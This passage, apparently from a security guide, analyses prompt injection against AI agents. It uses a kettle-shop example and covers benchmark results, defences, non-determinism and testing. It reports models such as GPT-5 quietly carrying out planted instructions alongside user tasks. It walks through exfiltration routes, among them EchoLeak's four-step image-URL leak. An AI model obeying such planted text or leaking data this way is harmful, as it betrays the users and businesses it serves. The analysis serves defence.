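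Limits outside the model can still work. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which separate software decides whether a tool call may run, and David C's design advice relies on such software. The shop's check that a refund doesn't exceed the price of the order works no matter what the model has read.

### Measuring success across 19 models

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is a large test of how often planted instructions succeed. It ran 19 models as agents doing software work, each in an isolated computing environment where it typed one command at a time and read the result. The 40 tasks included fixing bugs, organising files, writing documentation and setting up servers.

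The researchers wrote 56 attack scenarios:

- 13 tampered with data
- 12 gave the attacker extra access
- 11 stole data
- 10 damaged the system or disabled its safeguards
- 10 brought in untrustworthy software

The simulated attacker hid the instructions where an agent would naturally come across them, such as in files, settings, archives and command output. Like the kettle reviewer, the attacker planted the text in advance and had no access to the system prompt or the user's input.

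Nguyen and colleagues collected 41,824 runs with an attack, 26,220 of them without defences, and 720 runs without an attack for comparison. For each run, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged from the record whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and a separate program checked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed credential. Averaged over the 19 models, the attack success rate without defences was 19.6 per cent according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4 per cent according to the program. The table shows ten of the models.

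| Model | Success, by judge | Success, by program | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 14.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
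| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

The lowest figure, 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading. A spending limit cut many of that model's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence of robustness. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result has a similar problem, because the model rarely finished the user's task and may also have been too weak to finish the attacker's.

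GPT-5's result is more worrying for a company with a live product. The model often treated planted instructions as a normal part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs. In the kettle shop, the customer would get a helpful answer and have no reason to complain, even though the model had also followed the stranger's instructions.

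More capable models were not reliably safer. Across 16 of the models, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, was a weak −0.28, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Models that took more steps in ordinary runs tended to be more vulnerable (a correlation of about 0.5), but within a single model, attacks were no more likely to succeed in longer runs.

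Attack success varied widely by task. Attacks succeeded in 51.6 per cent of runs on a technical writing task and 4.6 per cent on an image-processing task. Agents were not reliably more careful when working on security, as attacks succeeded in 49.1 per cent of runs on one security task.

No model explicitly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs. In most runs, the agent neither followed the planted instruction nor refused to continue. A good assistant would ignore the planted sentence and answer the customer rather than refuse. In an earlier version of the data, 98 of the 100 refusals left the user's task undone.

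The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is not very reliable on individual runs. Human annotators reviewed 219 runs. Among those they could compare with the judge's verdicts, they found 60 in which the attack had influenced the agent, and the judge had missed 24 of them. However, the sample deliberately included many difficult cases, and the judge also counted some failed attacks as successes. On a larger sample, a majority vote of three judges from different companies agreed closely with the human annotators and found success in 17.6 per cent of runs, compared with 19.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini alone. The overall average is therefore probably about right.

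### Why the average does not transfer to other products

INFUSE used one simple harness for its main results. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated 456 of the successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, without changing the model or the task. Only 102 (22.4 per cent) worked again. Some of the others might also have failed on a second try in the original harness, so the change of harness may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a company can't assume that its own product has the same risk as the table shows for its model.

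A comparison with another test makes the point more strongly. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine openly available models as banking assistants, with 576 scenarios for each. Attackers hijacked between 82 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the model. Four of the models also appear in INFUSE:

| Model | INFUSE, by judge | Zhu and colleagues |
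|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4% | 96.0% |

The two tests used different tasks, tools, attacks and definitions of success, so neither result is wrong. But a success rate is of little use for judging a model without a description of the test.

INFUSE is also a limited guide to late 2026, partly because many of the models it tested are old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Llama 3 models date from earlier generations, and Claude 3 Haiku went out of service before the researchers could finish testing it. The attacks were fixed and written by hand, so the test doesn't measure how models withstand an adaptive attacker who studies one product and keeps trying. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models.

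### What the defences achieved

The researchers compared defences using five models and a set of 20 attacks on up to ten tasks. They chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, because a defence has no measurable benefit where attacks already fail. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 58.2 per cent of runs in this subset, about three times the average for the full test. The results below are useful for comparing defences, but they don't predict success rates elsewhere.

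| Defence | What it does | Success, by judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Tells the model to follow only the original task, and repeats this after each result | 14.3% |
| Delimiter isolation | Puts labels around outside content and warns the model not to obey it | 25.7% |
| Input transformation | Has a model rewrite outside content as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Screens outside content with a separate safety model | 43.8% |
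| Llama Guard | Screens outside content with a separate safety model | 44.0% |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because for four of the five models the researchers tried the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks. Still, the reminders were the simplest defence and worked best, and the kettle shop could add them in an afternoon. About one attack in seven still succeeded, and the researchers didn't test attackers who know about the reminders and word their instructions to get around them.

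The two screening models probably did poorly because their makers designed them to catch harmful conversation. A planted instruction to edit a settings file is harmful only because the user never asked for it. Rewriting the content sometimes backfired, raising attack success by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

The side effects of instructional hardening also depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed more user tasks (up 42.4 points), perhaps because the planted text no longer diverted it, while Gemma 3 12B completed fewer (down 16.9 points). A shop that adds such a defence should therefore test ordinary customer requests as well as attacks.

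In a separate experiment, the researchers tested Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models given extra training to resist prompt injection. The training reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent for the smaller model and from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent for the larger one.

They also tried two systems that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model. One was an adaptation of Progent, which allows only the actions that the user's task requires. The other borrowed CaMeL's central idea of fixing the rules for handling data before the agent reads anything untrusted. Neither measurably lowered the judged success rate. With Progent, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent, and three of the four models with usable data completed less than half as many of their users' tasks as before.

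There are two reasons for caution in treating these results as evidence against outside limits. First, the judge counts an agent as compromised if it adopts the attacker's goal, so an attack could count as successful even if the restrictions blocked it. Second, the agents could type almost any command, which makes it hard for a program to predict what a command will do. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations for this setting. The kettle shop's refund function is much easier to check, because each call contains only an order number and an amount.

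## What non-deterministic output does to testing and security

Language models in live products are non-deterministic, which means the same request can produce different output. A planted review that has no effect in one conversation with the shop's assistant may succeed in the next, even if both customers ask the same question. With the old web form, a programmer who entered an order number and saw the right result could expect the same result the next day.

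### Random sampling

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model computes a score for every token it could produce next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the next token has a 90 per cent chance of starting an ordinary reply and a 10 per cent chance of starting a refund call. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of an ordinary reply rises to 98.8 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero.

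The formula can't divide by a temperature of zero, so at that setting the software always takes the token with the highest score. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says that, in theory, this makes every step deterministic.

Even if temperature zero made the output fully deterministic, it wouldn't make the assistant secure, because each exact text would either always work or never work, and the attacker can choose the text. In the example, temperature zero would stop the refund call entirely. But if an attacker found a wording that gave the refund call a 51 per cent probability, the model would make the call every time instead of about half the time.

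### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. On a calculator that keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but they have the same problem and do vast numbers of additions for each token.

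The order of addition depends partly on other people's requests. To save time, a provider's server groups requests that arrive together and processes them as a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the chips split up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The kettle customer's message may share a batch with three other requests at night and with fifty at noon, and the model's scores will then differ slightly.

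Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that varying server load is the primary reason nearly all providers' models are non-deterministic, and that it affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), their point is that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch a request joins. Many engineers used to blame parts of a chip working in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order, which He and colleagues argued is not the main cause.

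Such tiny differences usually have no visible effect, because the same token still scores highest. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The model then produces a different word, and everything after it may differ too. In the shop's assistant, one of the tied tokens could start a reply and the other a tool call.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's service occasionally diverged even with a fixed seed, the number that makes a random draw repeatable. Most of the divergences occurred at a small number of positions in the text. Testing can easily miss such rare divergences, but a busy shop will encounter them.

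The problem also occurs above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the numerical differences as shifts in each token's probability, which affect random sampling. The paper also raises the possibility that an attacker could use the variation to learn about a provider's hardware or how busy its servers are.

A provider can largely remove the numerical variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and Thinking Machines Lab has published code for this. A company that rents its model can't install that code on the provider's servers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that regression suites, the tests developers rerun after every change, commonly rely on the assumption that a prompt and its settings fully determine the output. A test that passed yesterday may therefore fail today only because the server is busier.

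### Changes in the context and the model

Much of the variation in a live product's output comes from differences in context between requests that look the same. The harness assembles a new context for every call, and the customer's question is a small part of it. If somebody posts a new review, the retrieval system may select different passages. The assistant's notes on the customer may have changed since last week, and a courier may have updated the delivery record. A developer who tests with a new account and three sample reviews is testing a different context from the one a customer with two years of notes will get.

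The AI company can also change the model, and the shop may not notice. Providers often let developers request a dated version, which protects against an unannounced new model, but other parts of the provider's setup can still change. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that even models whose weights anyone can download perform differently from one provider to another. Likely reasons include differences in the templates that arrange the context and in how much the stored weights are rounded.

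In 2026, a changed default caused professional testers to mislabel some of their test runs. The security company Gray Swan had been testing Anthropic's models with and without "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Then Anthropic changed its service so that the newest models used thinking unless a developer explicitly turned it off. Gray Swan's software left the setting blank, so its runs labelled "without thinking" used thinking. Anthropic disclosed the error in September and published corrected results. A shop can guard against this by stating every setting explicitly, even when the default is already what it wants.

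When certain safety filters at Anthropic block a request, an older model may answer it instead. In a September test of planted instructions, this happened in 60 per cent of runs sent to Claude Fable 5 and 23 per cent of runs sent to its successor, Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering under the Fable 5 name.

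The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic announced it would covertly weaken some answers about building advanced AI, for example by altering the user's prompt. After strong criticism, the company dropped the plan within 48 hours. Customers were right to object, because nobody can properly test a product whose supplier secretly changes the requests.

### The chance of success in repeated attempts

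If an attack can fail once and succeed later, the attacker has a reason to keep trying. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is very small, this is close to *k* × *p*. Fifteen attempts at 0.2 per cent each give a combined chance of about 3 per cent.

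Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, provides measurements to compare with this formula. It reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which grew out of a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that competition. The July version of the benchmark had 28 scenarios, covering coding, other tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Its 1,130 attacks had worked well across several models and were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

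The table compares the measured chance of at least one success with the formula's prediction. The last two rows come from an older Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Because the tests differ, these rows can't show how much Anthropic's models improved.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted by the formula |
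|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row. Rounding matters for the smallest figures. A published 0.2 per cent could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 per cent, which would put the prediction for Opus 5 anywhere from 2.2 to 3.7 per cent. But rounding can't explain why the formula predicts almost 38 per cent where the measured figure is 20 per cent.

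The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. The 3.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average, but the formula uses it as the chance of success in every scenario. Suppose attacks succeeded 31 per cent of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine. The average would still be 3.1 per cent. After 15 attempts, an attacker would have a 99.6 per cent chance of having succeeded in the weak scenario and no chance in the others, for an average of 10 per cent.

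The formula is concave in *p*, meaning that each equal increase in *p* adds less than the one before. Its second derivative, −*k*(*k* − 1)(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 2), is negative for any *k* above 1 and any *p* below 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's results can never exceed its result for the average input. Applying the formula to the average *p* can therefore overstate the average result across scenarios, even if the formula is exactly right within each one.

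A simple mix of vulnerable and resistant scenarios comes close to the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt worked 14.5 per cent of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the others, the average success rate would be 3.1 per cent for one attempt and 19.4 per cent for 15. The real mix is certainly less uniform, and many other mixes would fit as well.

The kettle shop is a single scenario, so a benchmark average of 20 per cent would be wrong for it. If its assistant resembled one of the six weak ones, 15 attempts would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and if it resembled one of the others, they would never succeed. The shop could find out which case applied only by testing its own assistant.

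The formula can also underestimate the chance of a successful attack because it assumes that *p* stays the same. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The benchmark doesn't measure this because its attacks were fixed in advance. The stranger's kettle review can't adapt, but each time the retrieval system selects it is another attempt.

### How much the benchmark shows

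The models differ enough to affect which one to choose. The other two GPT-5.6 variants did worse than Sol: attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4 per cent of the time against Terra and 43.9 per cent against Luna. A company that switched from Sol to Luna would stay within the same product family but use a model against which attacks in this test succeeded more than twice as often. Outside Anthropic's own models, Muse Spark had the best result, at 16.5 per cent.

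In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) takes the results as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, though he considers general prevention impossible. The figures support the claim of progress, but they can't settle whether general prevention is possible, because a benchmark only measures the attacks it includes.

A later test of Opus 5 shows how much depends on the selection. In September, Anthropic published results from a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 rose to 0.4 per cent for one attempt, 3.6 per cent within ten and 4.8 per cent within 15, more than double the earlier 15-attempt figure.

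Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks to the test, and now ran it with Anthropic's safety filters on, so an older model answered some requests. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded at about the same low rate whichever model answered, so the new scenarios are the more likely explanation. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rates, at 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent for 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

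### Testing, reproducing and repairing an attack

Suppose a developer at the shop writes a test review with a planted instruction and asks the assistant about kettles. The assistant ignores the instruction, so the developer marks the test as passed. If the attack works 3 per cent of the time, a single test will miss it 97 times out of 100.

More runs without a success put a tighter upper limit on how often an attack could work. If an attack has a chance *p* of working, the chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs without a success, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. To get below 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000 runs, which would cost $450 at the 15 cents per message in the earlier example.

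That is practical for a test of refunds, but probably not for every wording a developer can think of. The result applies only to the attack, context and model tested. It is better to devote most of the testing to attacks that could cause serious harm, and to spread the runs over different customers' questions and times of day.

Many test suites use a second language model to judge the answers, and its verdicts can vary too. If an attack has a concrete effect, such as a refund or an email, the test should check for that effect with ordinary code. A judge model is still useful for questions such as whether a reply gave misleading advice.

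Non-determinism also makes reports of attacks harder to handle. Suppose a customer sends the shop a screenshot in which the assistant recommends a stranger's payment page. A developer asks the same question ten times and gets ten good answers. If the attack works 3 per cent of the time, there is about a 74 per cent chance that all ten attempts will miss it, so ten good answers are not a good reason to close the report.

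The developer may also be running the wrong test, because asking the same question again doesn't recreate the original context. Recreating it requires the system prompt, retrieved reviews, customer notes and tool results from the original conversation, along with the model's version and settings. Even if the attack never recurs, the developer can search the saved context for the planted text and delete the review that contained it.

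Testing a fix takes more runs than demonstrating the problem. Suppose an attack worked in five out of 100 runs, and the developer then rewrites the system prompt. Even if the rewrite did nothing, there would be a 36 per cent chance that the attack would fail in all of the next 20 runs. It takes 59 runs without a successful attack to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The developer should also try variations of the attack and some ordinary customer requests.

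A fix in ordinary code is easier to verify. If the refund function rejects any amount above the price of the order, a few tests around that price can show that the check works, and it will treat the same input the same way every time. The shop should therefore put any rule that must always hold into code and use the model for tasks where an occasional mistake is acceptable.

### Handling the model's output as untrusted text

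The same reasoning applies to everything the model writes. Even after a thousand well-formed replies in testing, the next one may be malformed, or an attacker may have influenced it through a review. Code that displays the model's text, puts it in a database query or runs it as a program should treat it like text from an unknown visitor. This holds even when the user is a trusted employee, because the output also depends on everything else in the context.

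For a chat window, the main precaution is escaping, which converts characters that a browser might treat as code into harmless text. The website can also block images from outside addresses, which prevents the image-request leak described earlier. If the assistant needs to show links, the code can allow only links to the shop's own pages. The email template needs the same care as the chat window, but developers can easily forget it because they rarely look at it.

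Database queries are harder to secure when the model writes them itself. The order lookup can use a parameterised query because the programmer has written the command and the model supplies only an order number. But suppose the shop's manager asks a reporting assistant which kettles customers returned most often, and the model writes the whole command to find out. Parameterised queries don't help here because the command itself is untrusted. The assistant should connect through a database account that can only read, and only from tables without customers' personal data. A time limit prevents a badly written query from slowing down the shop.

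Running model-written programs is even riskier. A developer who needs to, as Saboo and Dong did to calculate deductions from refunds, should run them in an isolated environment with no passwords or network connection. The kettle shop could avoid the problem, because a fixed function can subtract a deduction from a price.

Developers often require a model to produce output in a set format, such as a form with an order number and an amount. This makes the output easier to check, but correctly formatted output can still be wrong, such as a £400 refund for a £40 kettle. If the output doesn't fit the format, the code should reject it and perhaps run the model again, rather than guess at the intended output.

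### Software packages that do not exist

The model's text can be dangerous even when no attacker has touched the context. Programmers build software largely from packages, collections of ready-made code that anyone can download by name from public registries. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns one of these made-up names can register it and upload malicious code, and the next programmer or coding agent to follow the recommendation will install it.

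In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. In the samples and follow-up answers, the models named about 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7 per cent did not exist. The average share of non-existent packages was at least 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for openly available ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may well be lower now.

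The attack depends on some of the invented names recurring, because an attacker would have little chance of registering the right name if the model made up a new one every time. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. The invented name came back in all ten runs in 43 per cent of cases and never came back in 39 per cent. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking the model ordinary programming questions, without access to the victim's systems.

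Checking that a package exists before installing it is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered the name. A company can keep a list of approved packages and have a person review any addition. This slows programmers down a little, but it also protects against typing mistakes, which attackers have exploited in the same way for years.

### A false answer about a fare

A customer can also rely on false output directly. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had travelled. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the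 airline refused the request.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline was liable despite the link to the correct policy, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

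The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Given the date, the chatbot was probably not a large language model. The reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, though, and a language model makes such mistakes harder to find beforehand because the company can't read every answer it might give. The decision is less helpful to somebody who tricks a chatbot into promising a free kettle, because Moffatt won partly by showing reasonable reliance on the answer, which would be difficult for a customer who had deliberately produced the false promise.

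For questions about refunds and deadlines, the shop can have the model select a passage from the published policy and ordinary code display it word for word. The model may still select the wrong passage, but it can't invent a 90-day deadline.

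## What tool access adds

A model without tools can only mislead the person who reads its output. Once a harness turns that output into tool calls, the model can open records, send mail and move money. An attacker who plants instructions in a review can then trigger these actions using permissions the attacker never had.

### How a tool call works

Before the shop's assistant can issue a refund, the harness has to list the refund tool in the model's context. Each tool's listing contains its name, a description in ordinary language and the values it needs. The refund tool's description might be "Returns money for an order". The model has little other information to use when it chooses a tool, so the wording of the description affects which calls it makes.

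When the model writes a call, the harness attaches a credential before running it. The credential is usually a key or an access token, a string that lets software act for a particular account. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the model's part of this loop as

*A*ₜ ~ π(· | *H*ₜ)

Here *H*ₜ is everything in the context at step *t*, π is the model, and *A*ₜ is the action drawn at random from the model's probabilities. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the result of each call enters the context with the label "tool" and without any safety check. A courier's delivery time and a stranger's review get the same label, which records how the text arrived but not who wrote it.

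### Whose authority the call carries

The refund reaches the shop's payment company with the shop's credential, so the company's log shows that the shop refunded £40 on a certain order. The entry looks the same whether the customer asked for the refund, a sentence in a review prompted it, or the model made a mistake.

The shop can tie tool calls to the customer's identity. Its order lookup already takes the account number from her login, and a stricter design would give the harness a token that grants access only to her account and only during the conversation. But a login cannot identify who wrote the text that prompted a call. The reviewer's sentence reaches the model during the customer's session, so any call it causes runs with her authority as well as the shop's.

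The reviewer can't look up an order, but the assistant can, and the reviewer's text gets it to do so, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. Every credential involved is genuine, so checking credentials more strictly doesn't help. Chu calls this pattern "principal trust inversion" and traces every tool-layer attack in a survey of 116 papers to it, although the category is so broad that almost any such attack would fit.

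An attacker can misuse this authority in two ways that He and colleagues distinguish. Planted text may cause an extra call, such as an email to a stranger when the customer only asked about cracks. The harness can prevent that by not offering the email tool for such questions. Planted text may also change the values in a call the customer did ask for, such as the link in her refund confirmation. Removing the tool can't prevent this, because her request needs it.

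Connected services can also mishandle each other's tokens. If the shop's connector accepted any valid token, including one that a courier had issued for its own website, anyone holding a courier token could read the shop's orders. If the connector also forwarded the shop's token to the courier, the courier couldn't tell the two companies apart. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes both faults and warns that forwarding tokens can create a confused deputy. The protocol's *Security Considerations* requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and to use a separate token for any service behind it. These rules only establish which program is calling, so a program that has read a planted review can still meet them.

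### Willison's three conditions

In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a simple test for whether an attacker could steal data through an agent. Theft becomes possible when the agent has:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

The shop's assistant meets all three conditions. It can read orders, addresses and its notes on customers. It also reads reviews and emails from strangers. It can send data out through its email tool, through links and images in its replies, and through the easily overlooked values it passes to the outside firm's connector. A planted review could lead the model to look up the customer's address and send it out through any of these channels.

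The shop could remove the private data by answering questions about reviews with a separate call to the model that has no access to order lookup or customer notes. An instruction planted in a review could then expose nothing worth stealing except the customer's question. The shop would have to show the resulting summary directly to the customer, because the summary might still contain the stranger's instruction, and passing it back to the main assistant would give that instruction to a model that can open orders.

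Removing the untrusted content is harder. Ordinary code could count the reviews that mention cracks and give the model only the number, so an instruction written in a review wouldn't reach the model. But the support assistant has to read incoming email to be useful, and couriers' delivery notes may also contain text that strangers wrote.

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison considers the outgoing channel generally the easiest of the three to remove. The shop could send emails only from a fixed template, and only to the address on the customer's account. It could also block outside links and images, and let the connector accept only an order number. Planted text might still influence the model, but the customer's address would stay inside the shop.

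OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The setting limits outgoing network requests, but OpenAI says planted text can still make answers less accurate. Willison approves of the design because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker, which seems right, since Lockdown Mode would otherwise have little purpose.

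### Outgoing channels that developers miss

It is difficult to find every channel through which data can leave. Anthropic's old Slack connector, which the company no longer maintains, could leak private data through the messages it posted, even if only colleagues could read them, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Slack automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message, so a link with private data in its address delivered the data to whoever owned the linked site.

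Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's inbox without approval. In May 2026, Willison described research showing that those emails could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened the message. The kettle shop's rule of writing only to the customer's own address would therefore not prevent such a leak if the email template allowed images.

Claude's web-reading tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, with one exception: it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The rule prevented the model from building a new address out of private data. But the researcher Ayush Paul showed that the exception let a hostile site learn a user's name, city and employer from the links the model chose. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

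### Is removing a condition the only way?

Willison argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the combination entirely. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep looking for the other 5 per cent.

Anthropic's results for Claude Code, its coding agent, are the best evidence on the other side. In the agent's auto mode, software decides which actions to block instead of asking the user each time. Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this with 720 attempted attacks, using 72 scenarios Anthropic hadn't seen. None succeeded against three recent Claude models. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

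Treating the 72 scenarios as the sample, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 4 per cent. Counting all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to about 0.4 per cent, but they averaged ten per scenario, and ten failures of one attack reveal little about a different attack. Even the 4 per cent limit assumes that real attackers would try attacks similar to the testers'. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suggests that a malicious software package might still get through. The result is a good reason to prefer auto mode to having no check, but not yet to give an agent customer records, strangers' email and an open network connection all at once.

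### Harm without theft

The test covers only data theft. A planted review could get the shop's assistant to cancel an order or refund a customer who never asked for one, without sending the attacker any information. A competitor might be satisfied with that damage alone. The assistant's reply could also direct the customer to a fake payment page without using any private data. Only 11 of the 56 attack scenarios in the INFUSE test described earlier were attempts to steal data.

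A shop that has removed the outgoing channel should therefore check what each remaining tool could destroy, change or spend. Reading an order is harmless if the information can't leave, but deleting one still does harm.

The test also needs adjusting for a public product. Willison wrote it for people protecting their own data, who can trust what they type, but the shop can't trust what its customers type, and the chat reply itself can deliver somebody else's address to a customer who wants it. Almost every customer-service assistant therefore meets the second and third conditions, and its safety against dishonest customers depends on which records it can open in each conversation.

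### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal an organisation's data by sending one email to an employee. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the route:

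1. The attacker's email arrives and looks like ordinary business correspondence.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. The retrieval system adds the email to the context, together with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and puts private data into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program fetches the image automatically, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

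Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but the code that displayed its answers gave it an outgoing channel, which a developer who listed its tools might have missed. Microsoft had protected this route with a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites. The attack got past all three. It satisfied the browser rule by sending the request through one of Microsoft's own approved services.

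Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Microsoft said it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. This is only partly reassuring, because an employee would have noticed at most a broken image, and outsiders have no access to Microsoft's logs.

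EchoLeak stands out because the attacker needed only an email address, and because several safeguards failed in a single attack. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a live AI system. "Theft" is too strong if only researchers used the attack. EchoLeak is also the first only under a narrow definition, since Willison lists 14 earlier reports of the same general kind of attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, in February 2025.

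In May 2026, after the repair, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which records another flaw in the product that could expose information.

### Tool descriptions from somebody else

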